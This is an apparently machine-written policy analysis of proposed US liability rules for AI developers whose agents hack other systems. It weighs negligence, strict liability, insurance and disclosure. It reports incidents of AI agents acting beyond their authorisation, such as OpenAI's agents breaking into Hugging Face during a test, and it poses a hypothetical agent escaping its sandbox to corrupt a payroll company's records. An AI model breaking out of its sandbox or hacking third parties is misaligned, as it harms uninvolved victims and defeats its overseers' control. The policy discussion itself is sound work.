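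Hawley's allies think AI companies often behave like this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a one-page summary of Hawley's 2025 bill, describes companies that neglect safety to reach the market quickly. But its main example is chatbots that contributed to teenagers' deaths, so it is weak evidence about hacking. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. It also warned that liability law might penalize the wrong actors.

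The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach partly supports the premise. Hugging Face has indicated that it will not sue, so OpenAI may never have to compensate it. But OpenAI has faced other consequences. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI pointed out in its defense against the LASST suit that it had slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has also cited the hacks in his lawsuit against the company, and California's attorney general sued it in November over the breach.

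These costs depend heavily on publicity. A developer loses almost nothing if its agent breaks into a small company that never finds out, so the premise probably holds best for incidents nobody hears about.

### Would liability make developers more careful?

Hawley told the September hearing that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train agents if they knew they would be liable, as MeriTalk reports. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, likewise argues that lawsuits forced car, airplane, tobacco and opioid companies to make their products safer, restrict access to them, or both. But regulators were also pressing most of those industries at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits achieved.

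Research on liability gives mixed results. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice, most of which found no significant link between a higher risk of lawsuits and better care. Doctors are an imperfect comparison because insurance usually pays their damages, and their premiums often depend little on their own record. A large AI laboratory that pays its own damages should respond more to the risk of lawsuits. Direct evidence about software is scarce because courts have rarely made software companies pay for insecure products.

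Liability also deters developers only if victims can enforce it. With full liability in the example above, the developer's expected costs would rise by $4 million a year, and it would buy the $2 million safeguard. But if victims trace the attack to the developer, sue and win only one time in three, its expected liability falls to about $1.3 million. Adding the $500,000 of its own losses brings the total to about $1.8 million, so the developer saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

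Attacks by AI agents can be hard to trace. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Requiring developers to keep and search logs might therefore be a better deterrent than a larger fine.

The same applies to prison. In a 2013 review of research on crime, Daniel Nagin concluded that a high chance of capture deters people much more than a long sentence. Most of that research concerned ordinary crime, and an executive with a career to protect may fear even a small chance of prosecution. But people would soon stop fearing a ten-year sentence if prosecutors never sought it.

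The rule would probably lead more developers to take cheap, well-known precautions. The effect might be smallest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which tightened their testing after the summer's incidents without any new law, because companies that have not yet had a public accident have more left to fix.

### Should the hacker answer for the hack?

RedState objects that only the people who commit a crime should be liable for it. It compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers flee in their cars. Its example of a real culprit is TA419, a group of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials to trick their targets.

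Comparing an AI developer to the maker of a car used in a bank robbery doesn't work for unprompted hacking, because no user directs the attack. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, for example. If a car committed a crime without a driver, the police would want to question its manufacturer.

Even the Trump administration rejects letting a developer blame its agent. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's task force on AI, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). He was not endorsing the Hawley-Murphy bill, and he did not say whether he meant legal liability.

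The comparison works better for misuse, but even there carmakers aren't completely immune from liability. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without a common anti-theft device, and thieves learned from online videos how to steal them. In 2023 the companies agreed to settle with owners for about $200 million, and several cities sued them over the resulting crime. An agent also does much more for a criminal than a getaway car does, because it can carry out most of the crime.

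Several people can be responsible for the same harm. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release (The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*). Under this framework, a criminal who misuses an agent is responsible for the instructions, and the developer may still be responsible for the training. Hilbert's proposal does not settle how much each should pay.

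Pearson (2026), a law journal comment, proposes shielding end users of AI from negligence claims because models are so complex and unpredictable. This would move liability further away from users than the sponsors propose. Such a shield is fair to someone whose shopping agent unexpectedly attacks a store. But a full shield would give users little reason to limit which passwords an agent has or check its work.

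There is some evidence that users take more care when manufacturers are shielded from liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents involving those aircraft then fell, probably because owners and pilots became more careful. The bill's separate rule for operators is useful because it gives them their own reason to be careful, although it covers only people who knowingly run an agent that causes damage recklessly.

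RedState's objection has some merit when it comes to punishment. A careless developer is less to blame than the person who used its agent to rob a bank, and should receive a lighter sentence.

### Would US companies fall behind China?

At the September hearing, Senator Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive with China in AI, and Senator Joni Ernst said she did not want the United States to fall behind, according to Roll Call. RedState warned that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect". Reason argued that Hawley's earlier bills would force companies to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools.

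The risk to the United States' lead depends on which safeguards the rule requires. The country will not lose its lead by disconnecting a hacking test from the internet, but it might lose part of it by delaying a leading model for several months. American courts could rarely impose the same delay on a Chinese laboratory.

A negligence standard limits this problem because a court can count lost progress against a safeguard when deciding whether a company should have used it. But companies may spend more than the law requires when they cannot tell what it requires, particularly if the penalty is prison. The China objection is therefore a better argument for making the rule clear than for having no rule.

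Liability can also encourage innovation. A 1993 study of American manufacturing industries by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. Manufacturing in the 1980s was very different from AI today, but the result gives reason to doubt that even a little liability would hold the AI industry back.

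The objection also leaves out the harm that American agents do to Americans. OpenAI's agents targeted US government data and an American company. If a laboratory can't stop its own agents from taking over its network, it may also have trouble keeping out Chinese spies.

### Would the rule restrict security research and open models?

Security firms build agents that can hack because their customers pay for that ability. Such a firm always meets the knowledge requirement, so its liability would depend entirely on whether a jury approved of its safeguards. A large firm can hire lawyers to document its safeguards, but a volunteer who publishes a free tool for testing networks might stop publishing it.

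The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers concerns access to computers under existing law, and may not protect somebody who builds an agent that other people misuse.

A broad exemption for research would defeat the purpose of the bill. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and such a test is security research by any ordinary definition. A better exemption would protect researchers who work on systems they have permission to test and who take basic steps to keep the agent away from other people's systems. People who publish tools would need a separate rule, perhaps one that punishes them only if they intend to help criminals.

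Open-weight models are a harder case. If prosecution is a serious possibility, developers' safest choice is to keep their models private. American companies would then publish fewer open-weight models, but defenders would still need them, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

The history of medical implants shows how suppliers can react to liability. In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over faulty jaw implants because it had supplied a small amount of material for them. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell compared with patenting of other medical devices. In 1998 Congress gave material suppliers special protection.

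The publisher of a free model is in a similar position because it earns little from each use and could face a large claim over any one of them. But unlike DuPont's material, the model itself may do the damage. Congress could reasonably exempt publishers from criminal liability unless they were reckless when they released the model, and still allow civil claims over models with unusual hacking ability.

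### Would companies disclose fewer incidents?

Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from the companies involved. OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' messages, and Anthropic searched old transcripts and reported an intrusion that nobody else had noticed. If such reports could help convict executives, company lawyers would try to shorten or stop them. The developer rule already gives some companies a reason not to test their agents, and the risk of conviction would also discourage companies from disclosing the results of tests they did run.

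Less disclosure would make everyone less safe, because a laboratory can fix a weakness after reading about a competitor's accident. Disclosure also appears to help victims. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%, which is a modest benefit, though the laws are also fairly inexpensive.

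Compulsory reporting would address much of the objection. Clayton said his task force was considering it, and cited a case in which Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August. The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Companies have no constitutional right to withhold evidence that incriminates them, although their executives can refuse to testify against themselves.

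Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece, recommends a reporting system like aviation's, with a deadline for reports and enough technical evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct what happened. To protect that process, aviation law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, though they can prove the same facts with other evidence. Congress could treat reports about agents the same way. It should not let a developer escape prosecution just by reporting a crime, but a lighter sentence for prompt and complete reports would give developers more reason to be honest.

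### What the alternatives would require victims to prove

The developer rule leaves some losses with the victim, as a hypothetical case shows.

An accounting firm uses an agent to sort invoices. The agent finds an unknown flaw in its sandbox, breaks into a payroll company and corrupts its records, which costs the company $10 million. The developer had tested the agent, limited its access and monitored it. No other precaution would have been worth its cost, and the accounting firm did nothing wrong.

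Under the Hawley-Murphy rule, the developer owes nothing because it had reasonable safeguards. The payroll company bears the loss unless it has its own insurance. Hawley's slogan for his plan was "if you break it, you pay for it", but in this case the developer does not pay for the loss it caused.

#### Strict liability

Under the strict liability that Paul Ohm urged, the payroll company would only have to prove that the agent caused its loss, and the developer would pay the $10 million.

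DT Next compares this strict liability to that of a tiger owner, who pays if the tiger bites a neighbor, however well trained or closely guarded it was. The editorial cites Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who notes that lawmakers also applied strict liability to early aviation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would apply it to the development of the most advanced general-purpose systems because the institute thinks reasonable care cannot eliminate dangers that nobody can anticipate. For less capable but still advanced systems, it would presume that developers were negligent but let them rebut that presumption.

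Strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to invent safeguards than the Hawley-Murphy rule does. Suppose the chance of a $10 million loss like this one is 20% a year, and a developer could halve it by inventing a better sandbox for $3 million. Under strict liability, the sandbox would save the developer an average of $1 million a year and pay for itself in three years. It would save nothing in damages under the Hawley-Murphy rule, because the developer does not pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The invention might even leave the developer worse off, since courts could then expect it to use the new sandbox everywhere.

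A negligence rule still rewards some inventions, such as a cheaper way to provide the safeguards the law already requires. A developer may also invent better safeguards to attract customers or avoid embarrassment. But these incentives seem weaker.

Strict liability also affects how many agents a developer runs. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that under negligence, people who take reasonable care have no reason to do a dangerous activity less often, even when the remaining risk outweighs the benefit. A laboratory with excellent safeguards could launch 50,000 agents on an experiment that needed only 5,000 and owe nothing for the accidents they caused, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for them.

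The drawback is that developers would pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, and some useful agents might never reach the market. Victims would also have less reason to protect themselves, although courts could reduce the damages awarded to a company that left its own systems unsecured. A startup with 14 employees may not have $10 million to pay in damages. If it doesn't, it would go bankrupt and the victim would go unpaid, so the startup would have little reason to worry about any loss larger than its assets.

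Strict liability fits civil claims much better than criminal ones, because it is reasonable to make a careful developer compensate a stranger but would be unjust to imprison that developer.

#### The AI LEAD Act

According to the product liability blog Drug & Device Law (2025), Hawley's 2025 bill with Senator Durbin would create four kinds of liability claims: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition.

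The payroll company would probably lose its claims for negligent design and failure to warn. For negligent design, it would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, but the developer had already taken every reasonable precaution. For failure to warn, it would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and that a better warning could have reduced it. The warranty claim would succeed only if the developer had promised something false, for example that its agents could not leave their sandbox.

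The strict liability claim is more promising. The U.S. Senate text makes the developer liable even if it "exercised all possible care", but the victim must still prove that the agent was defective, and the bill does not define a defective condition for this claim. The developer would win if a court asked whether a better design was available, but would probably lose if the court asked whether an ordinary customer would expect an invoice agent to break into a payroll company.

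A potentially bigger problem is that the bill mentions harm to businesses, but its enforcement section gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a different statute meant only a human being. If courts read the AI LEAD Act the same way, the payroll company could not sue. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress should fix it before copying the section into a bill about hacking.

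A pending New Jersey bill is stricter about fault. It would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. But it would not help the payroll company either, because the company never used the agent. Any liability rule for hacking has to protect people who never used the agent, because they are the usual victims.

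#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The headline of her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the draft as holding developers accountable for "harms caused by their agents". Wu reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, so it is at least meant to help victims like the payroll company.

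In the hypothetical, if the Act required the payroll company to prove negligence, the company would lose, as it would under the Hawley-Murphy rule. If the Act didn't require this, the developer would pay and would have the same incentive to invent better safeguards as under any other strict liability rule. The press release's headline refers only to harm, which suggests strict liability, but press releases often omit the legal standard. The draft is open for discussion, so Trahan could still change the standard.

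#### Compulsory insurance

Speakers at the October panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. After a major accident, operators give up the defense that they were not at fault.

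Insurance helps a liable developer pay, but it does not change who is liable. If Congress required AI developers to insure themselves against negligence alone, the payroll company would still get nothing. If Congress combined insurance with strict liability, the insurer would pay the $10 million, even if the developer was a startup that could not.

The effect on safeguards would depend on how insurers set premiums. An insurer that charged less for a better sandbox would reward the developer who invented it, and could inspect developers before an accident. But speakers at the panel expected insurers to have trouble pricing AI risks. An insurer that could not tell which of two sandboxes was safer would charge the same for both, and the inventor of the better one would gain little.

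A shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, and nuclear operators did set up an organization to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But a fund also weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because the company pays only part of the cost of its own carelessness. A cap weakens that incentive further, because losses above it fall on victims or taxpayers.

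| Scheme | What the payroll company must prove | Who bears the $10 million loss | Reward for inventing a better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy rule | That the developer knew or had reason to know the agent could hack, lacked reasonable safeguards and, probably, that this caused the loss | The payroll company | Small |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused the loss | The developer, if it can pay | Large, up to the value of the developer's assets |
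| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect, and that it caused the loss | The developer if a court finds a defect and lets a company sue, otherwise the payroll company | Depends on how courts define a defect |
| CLAIM Act | Depends on whether the final text requires carelessness | The payroll company if it does, the developer if it does not | Small if it does, large if it does not |
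| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | That the agent caused the loss | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Depends on whether safer developers pay lower premiums |

(The table assumes that the final Hawley-Murphy bill would let private victims sue.)

### Combining liability with other rules

Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the harm is done. If patients die while a hospital's servers are down, damages may pay for new servers but can't undo the deaths. The panelists Keith covered doubted that liability laws would be enough to protect critical infrastructure, where the harm could go far beyond individual losses.

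AI companies have mostly discussed other kinds of law. OpenAI told Roll Call before the bill's announcement that it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", without endorsing his plan. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Under the draft, the government could block a model, with a judge's approval, if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

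Anthropic's threshold for blocking a model would leave out the Hugging Face breach and almost every other incident of 2026. Common Dreams suggests basing the required safeguards on what an agent has permission to do, which would cover more of these incidents. An agent that only summarizes memos would need few safeguards, while one that can run code and log into important systems would need isolation, limited credentials, logs and a reliable way to shut it down. Regulators could check these safeguards before an accident, though they would have to keep the list up to date.

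Liability and regulation can support each other, because regulation can require the obvious precautions and liability can give developers a reason to go beyond them. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for more research on combining different approaches to liability for agents.

The most promising combination seems to be strict civil liability when highly capable agents hack strangers, backed by compulsory insurance, with criminal penalties only for recklessness. Victims would get compensation without proving what happened inside a laboratory, and careful engineers would have little reason to fear prison. The law would also need to address contract terms, because a developer that can pass its liability to customers has less reason to prevent hacks. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that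 shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses.

This combination would still be expensive for developers, and insurers might refuse to cover the most capable agents at any affordable price. Congress would then have to choose between keeping those agents off the market and making taxpayers cover part of the risk, as it did for nuclear power in 1957.
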